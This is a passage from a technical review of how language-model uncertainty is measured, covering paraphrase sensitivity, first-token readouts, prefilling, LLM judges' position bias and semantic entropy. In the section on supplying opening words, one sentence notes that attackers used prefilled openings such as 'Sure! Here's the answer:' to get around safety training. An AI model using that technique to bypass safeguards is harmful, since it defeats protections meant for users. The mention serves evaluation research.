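These three scores don't add up to a total, unlike the two variances in Cox and colleagues' formula. Taparia and colleagues point out that the sources overlap, since an ambiguous question can also make the sampled answers vary more.

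### Noise from wording, or weak knowledge?

Researchers disagree about why paraphrases lead to different answers. Cox and colleagues think the model has overfitted to particular wordings and fails to respond to their shared meaning. Taparia and colleagues take the differences as a sign that the question is ambiguous and that the model should respond with a clarifying question. The model may also have learned the answer only weakly, so that a small change in wording is enough to change its response.

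Ambiguity is the least convincing of these as a general explanation. One of Taparia and colleagues' own examples is the question of which Lloyd Webber musical premiered in the US on 10 December 1993. The model's answers vary across five paraphrases, even though the question is unambiguous and has one right answer. Paraphrasing can also miss real ambiguity. Another question, about Walter Matthau's first movie, could refer to his first credited role or his first appearance on screen. A faithful paraphrase would keep that ambiguity, and a model that always interprets the question the same way would show no input uncertainty.

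The other two explanations are compatible. As with reordered options, the effect of a wording changes the answer only if it is stronger than the model's preference. Suppose one wording doubles the odds of Canberra over Sydney and another halves them. If the model's underlying probability for Canberra is .55, the two wordings change it to .71 and .38. If it is .90, they change it to .95 and .82, so the answer is Canberra under both wordings, and the variance between wordings is less than a sixth as large.

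Disagreement between paraphrases predicted errors in two studies on TriviaQA, which it wouldn't do if it were noise unrelated to knowledge. Taparia and colleagues' input score predicted errors fairly well, and random sampling can't explain the result because the model always chose the most probable token. Cox and colleagues' between-paraphrase variance had an AUROC of .870 with four wordings, nearly the same as the .869 for within-paraphrase variance. That comparison is weaker evidence because sampling noise affects both variances.

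When a faithful paraphrase changes the answer to a factual question, an evaluator should usually trust the answer less. A change in the probability of one fixed string is weaker evidence that the model is uncertain about the answer, because the new wording may only have made short answers more likely.

### Is the sensitivity a product of rigid scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording comes from how evaluators score answers. Some evaluators compare the probabilities of fixed answer strings, while others search the reply for an exact pattern. Both methods can penalize a model for wording a correct answer unexpectedly. Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, and compared these methods with using a second language model to judge whether each written answer matched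 the reference.

When the researchers compared option probabilities, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation fell to half a point when they used the judge. Rankings of four open models also became more consistent, with the average correlation between templates rising from .30 to .92. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the original scoring program already recognised equivalent expressions, and its results were about as stable as the judge's.

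This is good evidence that average accuracy depends on the template less than earlier work suggested, at least for instruction-tuned models. It also casts doubt on Sclar and colleagues' largest gaps, since most of their results came from option probabilities. But Hua and colleagues didn't rescore those older models, so it is unknown how much of the 76-point gap would remain.

Accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change, for example if a new template fixes ten answers and spoils ten others. Hua and colleagues had people mark answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the mark was the same, right or wrong, under every template. The figure was 86% on ARC-Challenge, where the same Gemma model's accuracy barely changed, and 52% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Two different wrong answers count as agreement, so the answers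 themselves may have changed more often. When the judge marked the answers, the rankings of the four open models on GPQA had an average correlation of only .50 between templates.

Rigid scoring can't explain the changes that Kim and Kang found. Each answer and its correctness label stay the same under every prompt, so a correct answer marked wrong under one prompt is marked wrong under all of them. They also repeated the analysis with a stricter scoring rule, leaving out one dataset on which almost no answers passed. The average shift in the AUROC gap between stated confidence and the token score was .235, compared with .210 under the usual rule.

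The two studies are compatible. A judge can recognise a correct answer in whatever form the model writes it, so average accuracy stays steady when the prompt is reworded. The probability of a fixed string still depends on whether the prompt makes that form likely. Scoring with a judge therefore solves the problem for someone who needs only the answer, but not for someone who uses the probability as a measure of confidence.

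### Close variants and the strongest models

Most of the models in these experiments are small or old. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 newer models on 544 questions that people find easy. For one question, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, describes each group as an original and three variations in wording, objects or layout.

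The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated tries and the variants in a group, the average for these models fell to 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the best result. Each of the five models got at least one answer right in every group, so they often had the necessary ability but didn't use it reliably.

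Rewording may explain only a small part of this drop. A model with an independent 97% chance of success on each of four questions will get all four right only about 89% of the time, even if wording has no effect. The variants can also change the objects in a question, and repeated tries add random variation. Isolating the effect of wording would require comparing repeated answers to one prompt with answers to paraphrases that leave the content unchanged. Vision errors were a bigger problem, accounting for 73% of the wrong answers across the exam.

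The exam probably overstates how often these models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. The results also measure accuracy, not probabilities. A model that always writes its most probable answer would get full marks whether it gave the right answers a probability of .60 or .99, so high consistency on this exam doesn't show that a model's token probabilities are stable across prompts.

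## Comparisons of the first token with the full written answer

A first-token readout takes the most probable of the letters A, B, C and D as the answer to a multiple-choice question, without letting the model write anything. But an instruction-tuned model may put most of its first-token probability on "Sure", the start of its reasoning or a refusal. The four letters then share only the small remainder, and the most probable of them may not match the answer the model writes when allowed to continue.

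### How a small remainder becomes a confident score

Here is an invented distribution over the first token of a reply:

| First token | Probability | Share of the listed mass |
|---|---|---|
| Sure | .60 | – |
| The | .36 | – |
| A | .03 | .75 |
| B | .005 | .125 |
| C | .003 | .075 |
| D | .002 | .05 |

The listed letters have a total probability of .04. Evaluators usually renormalise by dividing each letter's probability by this total, which gives A an apparent confidence of .75. If replies opening with "Sure" or "The" conclude with B 80% of the time and with A 20%, the model answers A in only .03 + .96 × .20 = 22% of its replies, and B in 77%.

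In general, if $\mu$ is the listed mass, $q$ is the renormalised share of an answer and $r$ is its share among replies that open some other way, then

$$P(\text{answer}) = \mu q + (1-\mu) r,$$

so the renormalised share can be wrong by as much as $1-\mu$. That is .96 in the example, but only .03 when the letters hold .97.

This bound assumes that a reply opening with a letter also ends with that answer, which isn't always true. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "A possible answer could be C", where "A" is an article.

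A renormalised score therefore mixes up whether the model is about to answer at all with which answer it prefers. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) measures these separately. Renormalising is still common. For instance, *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) renormalises over the valid letters and prioritises questions for a larger model when the two leading letters have similar probabilities. In the example above, the gap between A and B would be .625, so the question would look easy.

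### Two studies from 2024

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often the first-token answer and the full written answer disagree. They tested six instruction-tuned models: three sizes of Llama 2 Chat, two versions of Mistral 7B, and Mixtral 8x7B. They took questions from MMLU and another 414 from OpinionQA, a set of American opinion-survey questions. They trained a classifier to sort each survey reply into an option or a refusal, and it was 99% accurate on test replies.

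On the survey questions, the most probable letter differed from the written answer 66.2% of the time for Llama 2 7B and 13.3% for Llama 2 70B. Refusals caused much of the disagreement, since Llama 2 7B refused about half of the questions, but a considerable part remained when refusals were excluded. Llama 2 7B also refused every MMLU question about moral scenarios, although its letter probabilities still produced an accuracy score for that subject.

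Telling the models to start with a single letter reduced but did not eliminate the mismatch for five of the six. Showing them a sample reply, "Answer: C", often made it worse. With that sample in the prompt, the first-token readout for Llama 2 70B was C about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly.

In a follow-up study, *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested which readout changes less when the question changes in ways that shouldn't matter. The table shows their MMLU results. The last two columns give the entropy, in bits, of a model's answers when the options are reordered, so lower numbers mean more consistent answers.

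| Model | Mismatch | Accuracy, first token | Accuracy, written | Entropy, first token | Entropy, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% | .87 | .56 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 43.1% | 1.04 | .68 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% | .96 | .62 |
| Mistral 7B | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% | .52 | .52 |

Written answers were more consistent than first-token choices for every model except Mistral 7B, which usually opened with a letter. This was also true when the researchers added typos or swapped words. When they added three options, such as "I don't know", the first-token choice changed on up to nearly 70% of questions for the Gemma and Llama models, far more often than the written answer did. For the two models whose first-token choices and written answers disagreed more than 50% of the time, written answers also showed less letter bias than first-token answers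 corrected with PriDe, which divides out a letter prior. Some of the letter bias in earlier experiments may therefore have come from reading letters that the model wasn't about to write.

Refusals exaggerate this advantage somewhat. A model that refuses a question however the options are ordered counts as perfectly consistent, which is why Llama 2 7B had a letter bias of zero on moral scenarios. But Gemma 7B rarely answered outside the options, and it had the largest gap in accuracy. Its replies usually began by repeating "Answer:", so Wang and colleagues also tried reading its third token. That made the letter readout slightly more robust, but still less robust than the written answer.

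### Supplying the opening words

If a model begins its reply with something other than the answer, the evaluator can use output prefilling, which means starting the reply with a fixed phrase and reading the probabilities of the next token. Attackers had used the same method to get around safety training, starting replies with words such as "Sure! Here's the answer:". Cappelletti and colleagues tried the phrase "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" with eight open models on 14 multiple-choice tests.

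Average accuracy rose for all eight models, by between 1.8 and 25.9 points. Asking in the prompt for only an option letter was less reliable. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, this request raised the share of questions on which a valid letter was the most probable token from 9.5% to 99.3%, and calibration also improved. For Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model, the share rose only from 10.7% to 41.2%. Prefilling can fail almost completely on other tasks. When models had to choose a number in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), Mistral 7B Instruct put less than .0001 of its probability on valid answers even with a prefilled opening.

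The letter probabilities of Llama 3.1 8B gave an accuracy of 68.4% on MMLU with prefilling and 63.1% without it. Without prefilling, a letter was the most probable token on fewer than one question in ten, so the letters' probabilities can carry a lot of information about the right answer even when they are small.

First-token probabilities can also be uninformative. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed models a multiple-choice question and a short note, and asked how many of 100 readers would answer the question correctly using only the note. The permitted forecasts were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. In one case, Qwen3-4B first wrote "A", answering the multiple-choice question, and then wrote "50". At the first token, the five permitted forecasts had a combined probability of about 5 in a trillion. Renormalising over the five produced a normal-looking forecast,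 but across three Qwen3 models such forecasts had an AUROC of .493, no better than chance.

Starting the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised the AUROC to .615. The probabilities were still poor, with an average squared error of .254, slightly worse than the .250 from forecasting 50% every time.

The same study includes a case where the small probability left on the listed tokens was informative. A widely used software package computes P(True), the model's probability that its own answer is right, from the token "True", although the prompt's labels lead the models to start with "(A" or "(B". On TriviaQA, "True" and "False" together typically held less than one ten-millionth of the probability. The raw probability of "True" had an AUROC of .473, but dividing it by the total for "True" and "False" raised the AUROC to .860. Low total probability on the listed tokens is therefore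 a reason to check a score against known answers, but the score may still be useful.

Prefilling also changes what the evaluator measures, because the probabilities are conditional on an opening that the model may never have written and that leaves no room for reasoning before the answer. Cappelletti and colleagues found that prefilled and freely written answers often had similar accuracy, but two methods can be equally accurate while getting different questions right.

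### Judges that do not lead with a verdict

Developers often use a language model as a judge, which reads two responses to the same request and picks the better one. To measure position bias, they show the judge each pair in both orders and count how often it changes its pick. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested whether this count depends on how developers read the verdict from the judge's output.

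The experiment used five small open judges and two sets of response pairs, JudgeBench and LLMBar. The prompt asked for exactly one character, such as X or Y. In the forced reading, the verdict was whichever of the two labels had the higher probability as the first token, even if the judge would have written something else. In the generated reading, the judge wrote up to 500 tokens, and a program searched the text for a conclusion such as "the answer is X". If the program found none, the judge tried again with a limit of 1,500 tokens.

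On JudgeBench, the three Qwen3 judges did not begin with a verdict in at least one of the two orders on 12% to 49% of pairs, compared with under 3% for Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini. The Qwen3 judges had 924 such pairs in total. The forced reading flipped on 89.7% of them, and the generated reading on 47.5%.

With two labels and no ties, a verdict flips exactly when the judge picks the same position in both orders. In the forced reading, 827 of the 829 flips favoured whichever response came first, so the verdicts on these pairs mostly reflected the order of the responses.

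The next table shows the effect across all pairs for the Qwen3 judges on JudgeBench. The mixed reading uses the first token when the judge starts with a verdict and generates text only when it doesn't.

| Judge | Labels | Led with a verdict in both orders | Flips, forced reading | Flips, mixed reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | X/Y | 88.5% | 65.8% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1/2 | 67.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% |
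| Qwen3-1.7B | X/Y | 66.3% | 87.5% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | A/B | 66.1% | 84.7% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | X/Y | 50.6% | 73.1% | 51.1% |

Even with the mixed reading, these judges flipped on more than half of the pairs, so the forced reading exaggerated a bias that was already severe. Qwen3-8B began its answer with a verdict far more often when the labels were 1 and 2 than when they were X and Y, and it always began with a verdict on LLMBar, where the comparisons are simpler. Llama 3.1 8B began with a verdict on 99.8% of JudgeBench pairs, but with a valid letter on only 9.5% of MMLU questions in the study by Cappelletti and colleagues. An evaluator therefore has to measure how often the answer begins with a verdict for each combination of judge, prompt and task.

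Accuracy hardly depended on the readout. The difference was under one point in seven of the ten combinations of judge, labels and test, and 6.7 points at most, because the judges were close to guessing on the pairs where the readouts disagreed. A judge that has no idea which response is better will be right half the time, whether it always picks the first response or picks one at random and sticks with it when the order is swapped. But its flip rate will be 100% in the first case and 0% in the second. The forced reading therefore misleads people who audit a judge for position bias more than people who only need its average accuracy.

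The first token can also mislead when a judge opens with X, explains its reasoning and concludes that Y is better. Among pairs where the judge led with a verdict, this happened on 5.5% for Qwen3-4B, 5.4% for Phi-3.5-mini, 2.8% for Qwen3-8B and none of the 300 for Llama 3.1 8B. Leading with a verdict more often didn't make a judge less likely to reverse it. Phi-3.5-mini led with one on 97% of pairs, yet its reversal rate was nearly the highest. The mixed reading can't detect these reversals, though it avoided generating text for 85.5% of the presentations.

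### Surveys of model opinions

Researchers also use letter probabilities to study which groups' opinions a model reflects. They give the model a survey question, renormalise the probabilities of the option letters, and compare the result with the distribution of people's answers. Survey questions have no right answer, so researchers can't use accuracy to detect when the letter probabilities misrepresent the model's answer.

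*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) applied this method to 43 models and 25 questions from a US census survey. The models put a large share of the probability on the letter A. After the results were averaged over different orders of the options, the base models' answers were close to uniform on every question, including whether the person had given birth in the past year, to which most people answer no. Instruction-tuned models' answers varied more, but even GPT-4's were closer to the census than to a uniform distribution on only 6 of the 25 questions.

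A model's near-uniform answers distort comparisons of how well it matches different groups. A model that splits 50–50 on a question will look more like a group that splits 55–45 than one that splits 90–10, even if it has learned nothing about either. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that, across several surveys, models appeared to best match the groups whose answers were most evenly spread. This undermines claims that a model represents a particular group, at least when those claims are based on letter probabilities.

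In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) compared eight readouts, including first-token probabilities. Ten open models simulated individual respondents to four political surveys, producing 32 million answers. The researchers then varied the order of the options and whether the options had letters. For models of 32 to 70 billion parameters, agreement between the versions was .27 for first-token probabilities, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Starting the reply with "My answer is" raised it only to .32. When the model wrote freely and then classified its own reply, agreement was .76. The alternatives to token probabilities also predicted German voters' choices much better, though the gains on an American opinion survey were small. The researchers advise against using token probabilities for such surveys.

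Another option is to ask the model to write out the percentages for a group. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, found that these stated distributions were closer to real survey results. However, the most popular answer in them differed from the most probable letter on 37% of questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. They argue that stated percentages reflect a model's knowledge of a group, while letter probabilities reflect how it would behave. The distinction is useful, but letter probabilities reflect behavior only if the model's reply would open with a letter. Stated percentages can also mislead in the way Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues described. One model's percentages matched Mongolia second best of 66 countries and regions, apparently because Mongolian answers were nearly uniform.

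A flawed readout doesn't always reverse a study's conclusion. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) had a judge classify free-text interview answers because letter probabilities are subject to position bias. They report that first-token probabilities supported the same main findings.

### Which models the results cover

Some models write the answers their letter probabilities predict, so a large mismatch shouldn't be assumed without testing. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) compared letter probabilities with written answers for the base version of OLMo-2 and a version trained further on example replies, and they matched in about 99% of cases or more. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) asked an OLMo model each opinion question 100 times and found that the distribution of its written answers was very close to its letter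 probabilities.

The evidence on judges is narrow because all 924 pairs come from Qwen3 models with at most 8 billion parameters. The other two judges contributed none because they nearly always began with a verdict. The program that searched for conclusions could also miss some. In 88 cases it found no verdict even after 1,500 tokens, and Villuri and colleagues excluded those pairs from both readings. They also turned off Qwen3's reasoning mode. In models that reason before replying, evaluators have to read the first token after the reasoning, as Ahnert and colleagues did. Token-probability methods were especially likely to yield invalid answers in such models.

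Closed models are harder to test because many don't return their token probabilities. GPT-4o returned only the 20 most probable tokens, though Marcuzzo and colleagues found that these consistently included the option letters. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) used ten sampled replies as a substitute when probabilities were unavailable. An answer that the model gives 5% of the time will be missing from ten samples about 60% of the time. But even a modest number of full replies can show how often a closed model opens with something other than a verdict.

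## Sampling studies that group answers by meaning

The best-known method that groups sampled replies by meaning estimates semantic entropy, the content term in the entropy identity, from about ten replies.

### How to compute semantic entropy

The evaluator samples the replies and records their token probabilities if they are available. The evaluator generates one more reply, with little or no randomness, to use as the answer to be judged.

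The next step is to test which replies share a meaning. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Kuhn and colleagues treat two replies as equivalent if each entails the other in the context of the question. The context is necessary because "Canberra" alone isn't a statement, so it entails nothing. A small model trained to label pairs of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral can do the test, and so can a general-purpose language model. The first reply starts a class. Each later reply is compared with one member of each existing class. It joins a class if the two replies entail each other, and starts a new one if it finds no match.

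The evaluator then gives each class a probability. The counted version uses the class's share of the replies. The summed version adds the length-normalised probabilities of the replies in each class and rescales the totals to sum to 1. Finally, the evaluator computes the entropy over the classes.

Here are ten invented replies to the question about Australia's capital:

| Reply | Times sampled | Length-normalised probability | Class |
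|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 3 | .50 | Canberra |
| It's Canberra | 2 | .67 | Canberra |
| The capital is Canberra | 1 | .68 | Canberra |
| Sydney | 2 | .45 | Sydney |
| It's Sydney | 1 | .56 | Sydney |
| Melbourne | 1 | .22 | Melbourne |

Counting gives the three classes probabilities of .6, .3 and .1, for a semantic entropy of 1.30 bits. Treating the six strings as separate answers would give 2.45 bits. Summing gives totals of 3.52, 1.46 and .22. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become .68, .28 and .04, for a semantic entropy of 1.09 bits.

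### The original experiments

Kuhn and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 and tested it on Meta's OPT base models, with up to 30 billion parameters. They used about 8,000 questions from each of two datasets: TriviaQA, which the models had to answer from memory, and CoQA, which supplies a passage to answer from. With the largest model, semantic entropy predicted errors with an AUROC of .83 on TriviaQA and .77 on CoQA. The ten replies to a TriviaQA question fell into 3.89 classes on average when the model's answer was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. Counting the classes alone gave an AUROC of .79, so the number of different answers accounted for most of the method's ability to predict errors on TriviaQA.

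The same Oxford research group, OATML, published a revised version in *Nature* in 2024, with Farquhar as first author. The 2023 formula took a plain average of the classes' log-probabilities. The new formula weights each log-probability by the probability of its class, which OATML found worked much better. The group also fixed software bugs that had made the 2023 results worse.

The new experiments used six instruction-tuned models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families and five sets of questions on trivia, general knowledge, biology, search queries and school mathematics. The models answered in full sentences, with no supporting passages. These are the average AUROCs over the 30 combinations:

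| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | .790 |
| P(True) | .698 |
| Entropy without grouping | .691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal state | .687 |

The comparison with ungrouped entropy is the most informative, because the two scores differ mainly in the grouping. The gain of about .10 is good evidence that differences in wording had obscured useful information about content. In one case, Llama 2 70B gave the same answer in several different sentences when asked which construction sector includes refineries and mills. Ungrouped entropy flagged the answer as unreliable, but semantic entropy didn't.

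### Later comparisons

Grouping seems to help less when answers are short. In *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to answer as briefly as possible and took five samples per question. Averaged over four tests, the AUROC for Llama 2 7B was .802 with semantic entropy and .777 with ungrouped entropy. For Falcon 40B Instruct, it was .782 and .754. These gains are about .03, compared with .10 in OATML's results. The models and tests differ from OATML's, but a smaller gain makes sense because there are fewer ways to word a brief answer.

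Newer scores often do better than semantic entropy. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues proposed one that allows for answers missing from the sample. It outperformed all seven alternatives significantly often across 40 combinations of model and test, but its lead over semantic entropy for the two models above was at most .026. P(True) can also outperform semantic entropy, as it did for the chat version of Llama 2 13B on TriviaQA, with an AUROC of .821 compared with .746.

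McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, ranked methods by how often each outperformed the others, using five models and four datasets. Three methods shared the top positions, all above semantic entropy. Two estimate the number of meaning classes, and the third, kernel language entropy, uses degrees of similarity. All three still compare replies by meaning, so the results are stronger evidence against the entropy formula than against grouping.

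### Claim-conditioned probability

Sampling is harder to apply to long texts. Two sampled biographies may differ because one discusses a person's family and the other their career, even if the model has little uncertainty about either. To address this, OATML split GPT-4's biographies into claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. On 150 claims about 21 people, this method detected false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was true, but it requires many extra replies.

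Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, avoid resampling by examining the alternatives to each word as the model writes. An alternative can express the same claim, contradict it, or change the subject, and only contradictions suggest that the claim may be wrong.

Suppose a model writes "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in March 1932". After "opened in", it might have these invented probabilities:

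| Next word | Probability | Relation to "opened in March" |
|---|---|---|
| March | .40 | Same meaning |
| Mar. | .05 | Same meaning |
| April | .10 | Contradicts it |
| February | .05 | Contradicts it |
| 1932 | .25 | Gives the year instead |
| Sydney | .15 | Gives the place instead |

Claim-conditioned probability pools the alternatives with the same meaning and ignores those that change the subject:

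$$\text{CCP} = \frac{P(\text{same meaning})}{P(\text{same meaning}) + P(\text{contradiction})} = \frac{.45}{.45 + .15} = .75.$$

"March" gets a value of .75, although its plain probability is only .40. To score a whole claim, the evaluator multiplies the values for its words, counting function words such as "in" as 1. If "1932" gets .90, the claim's confidence is .75 × .90 = .675.

In practice, an entailment model classifies the ten most probable alternatives to each word. Fadeeva and colleagues tested the method on English biographies written by four models, using an automatic fact-checker with access to Wikipedia as the reference. The method's AUROC ranged from .58 to .71, .04 to .07 higher than for the plain product of word probabilities. On 100 claims that people checked by hand, its AUROC was .78, compared with .67 for the plain product and .72 for the fact-checker. The lead over the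 fact-checker is uncertain with so few claims.

The method added only 8% to the time needed to write and score the biographies, not counting the time to split them into claims. But it has limits that sampling doesn't. If nearly all the probability is on words that change the subject, the ratio depends on a small remainder, like a renormalised letter score. And a model that has already written a wrong date may repeat it with near certainty. The study didn't test calibration, so its results show only that the score helps rank claims.

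### Grouping errors and graded similarity

Semantic entropy depends on an accurate test for shared meaning. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generations by hand and found that their entailment test was 92.7% accurate on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. If ten answers mean the same thing but the test puts one of them in a separate class, that one mistake raises the entropy from 0 to 0.47 bits.

The test can separate answers that agree or group answers that differ. When a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some replies said 1998 and others said 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so OATML's method put them in different classes and wrongly flagged the answer. OATML also found that the test had treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as equivalent answers to a question about which organ encephalitis inflames. The group recommends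 checking examples from the intended use before relying on the method.

Graded similarity avoids an all-or-nothing decision about whether two replies mean the same thing. The evaluator scores the similarity of each pair of replies from 0 to 1, puts the scores in a matrix, divides it by the number of replies, and computes the entropy of its eigenvalues. For two replies with similarity $s$, the eigenvalues are $(1+s)/2$ and $(1-s)/2$. The entropy is 0 bits for identical meanings and 1 bit for unrelated ones, as with ordinary classes. If "1998" and "1 October 1998" have a similarity of .8, the eigenvalues are .9 and .1, and the entropy is .47 bits.

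Kernel language entropy is one such method. Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, developed another, called spectral uncertainty. It first has a language model write several clarified versions of the question, and then samples answers to each. The table shows how well different methods predicted errors, measured by AUROC:

| Method | TriviaQA, Phi-4 | TriviaQA, Llama 4 Maverick | Natural Questions, Phi-4 | Natural Questions, Llama 4 Maverick |
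|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | .847 | .716 | .762 | .702 |
| Kernel language entropy | .862 | .720 | .828 | .716 |
| Clarified questions, ordinary classes | .895 | .828 | .819 | .749 |
| Clarified questions, graded similarity | .919 | .848 | .816 | .750 |

The first two methods used ten answers per question, but the last two could use up to a hundred, so the fair comparisons are within each pair. There, graded similarity usually helped, but by .025 or less in all but one case. Each test had only 300 questions, so gains of that size could be due to chance. The clarified questions and extra answers made a bigger difference, especially for Llama 4 Maverick.

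Graded similarity can also introduce errors. Spectral uncertainty compares embeddings, which may place "opened in 1931" very close to "opened in 1932" because the wording is nearly identical, even though the two answers contradict each other.

### Unseen answers

Ten replies can't contain more than ten classes, so the counted version of semantic entropy can't exceed 3.32 bits. It also tends to be too low when a model has many possible answers, because some of them don't appear in the sample. McCabe and colleagues confirmed this by comparing estimates from small samples with estimates from 100 replies.

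Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species they haven't yet seen. A standard estimate uses the number of classes that appear exactly once:

$$\text{estimated classes} = \frac{kn}{n-f_1},$$

where $n$ is the number of replies, $k$ is the number of classes seen, and $f_1$ is the number seen once. In the Canberra example, $n=10$, $k=3$ and $f_1=1$, so the estimate is 3.3 classes. If every reply is different, the formula divides by zero. McCabe and colleagues therefore combine it with an estimate based on graded similarity, and use the result to correct the entropy. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, the correction lowered the mean squared error from between 1.64 and 2.04 to between .69 and .83, depending on the model.

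Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues use token probabilities instead. They add up the probabilities of the distinct strings in the sample and treat the remainder as unseen. One of their examples compares two cases in which the sampled strings have the same relative probabilities, but the total is .80 in the first and .40 in the second. Ordinary semantic entropy is the same in both cases because it rescales each total to 1. Their score is 1.83 bits in the first case and 2.20 bits in the second.

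But the unseen probability includes new wordings of answers already in the sample, so this correction brings back some uncertainty about wording. The problem is small for answers of a word or two, but for long replies nearly all the probability is on strings outside the sample. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues therefore limit their claims to short answers.

A small sample may distort the estimated entropy without much changing how answers rank by uncertainty. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) varied the number of replies from 5 to 25 for Llama 3.1 8B in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*. The AUROC of confidence scores based on meaning classes stayed largely stable, while their calibration improved up to about ten replies and then levelled off. Finding the least reliable answers can therefore take fewer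 samples than estimating an accurate probability.

### Sampling temperature

The temperature setting controls how random the replies are. The software divides the model's scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so a low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely tokens and a high one spreads it out. Temperature therefore affects semantic entropy, because at a very low temperature all ten replies may agree even if the model's original probabilities were split between two answers.

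Kuhn and colleagues got the best results on TriviaQA at a temperature of 0.5, whereas OATML later used 1. Lamb and colleagues instead chose the temperature that best fit the tokens of known correct answers. The table shows how well the counted version of semantic entropy predicted errors by Qwen 2.5 7B, measured by AUROC. The model produced each judged answer by choosing its most probable token at each step, so the temperature didn't affect these answers.

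| Test | Temperature 1 | Temperature .5 | Tuned temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | .755 | .833 | .849 |
| Natural Questions | .690 | .749 | .758 |
| SQuAD (questions about a supplied passage) | .590 | .653 | .707 |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raised the AUROC by 0.06 to 0.08, nearly as much as OATML gained from grouping. Comparisons between methods are therefore hard to interpret if the researchers used different temperatures. Tuning the temperature added a further 0.01 to 0.05, improved calibration over meanings overall, and did better than two more complicated corrections that can treat individual tokens differently. Lamb and colleagues argue that those corrections overfit to filler words, whereas a single temperature has to suit the whole reply.

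Tuning the temperature requires questions with known answers, and the best temperature for short factual questions may not be best for other tasks. A cut-off such as 1 bit also applies only at the temperature for which the evaluator chose it.

### Cost and probes

OATML estimates that semantic entropy takes roughly ten times as much computation as answering a question once. Generating the replies takes most of that computation. Ten replies require at most 45 pairwise comparisons, each in two directions, and a small entailment model can do these with little computation.

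A probe could avoid the extra replies. Probes are small classifiers that read a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text. In 2024, Han, Kossen and colleagues proposed semantic entropy probes, which are trained to predict from hidden states whether sampling would produce high semantic entropy. Training a probe requires many sampled replies, but no labels marking answers as right or wrong. Once trained, the probe needs only one pass through the model.

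The main doubt is whether probes work on new kinds of questions. OATML tested a related classifier that used hidden states to predict correctness directly, and it performed worse on questions from a dataset it wasn't trained on. McCabe and colleagues cite work finding that internal signs of truthfulness are hard to generalise. A probe for semantic entropy has a different target and may transfer better, but even a perfect one would still have the two failures described next.

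### The same error every time

A model that always gives the same wrong answer has a semantic entropy of zero. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls this a self-consistent error, and counts one only when the model's main answer is wrong and 15 further samples all have the same meaning. Fifteen matching samples don't show that the model is certain, since they can easily miss a less likely answer.

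Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues report that Falcon 40B Instruct, when asked who created the fictional character Sergeant Cuff, answered Charles Dickens instead of Wilkie Collins, with a semantic entropy of zero. The same model correctly answered that "albedo" is the term for how well a heavenly body reflects light, also with a semantic entropy of zero. Better grouping couldn't separate these two cases, because each set of replies already formed a single class.

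Such errors can be common. In the CoQA experiment by Kuhn and colleagues, the ten replies to a wrongly answered question fell into only 1.77 classes on average. Since every question has at least one class, at most 77% of these questions had more than one. For at least 23%, then, all ten replies were in the same class, and the counted version of semantic entropy would be zero. Some of these questions may have been answered correctly but marked wrong, since the automatic marking relied on word overlap with a reference answer.

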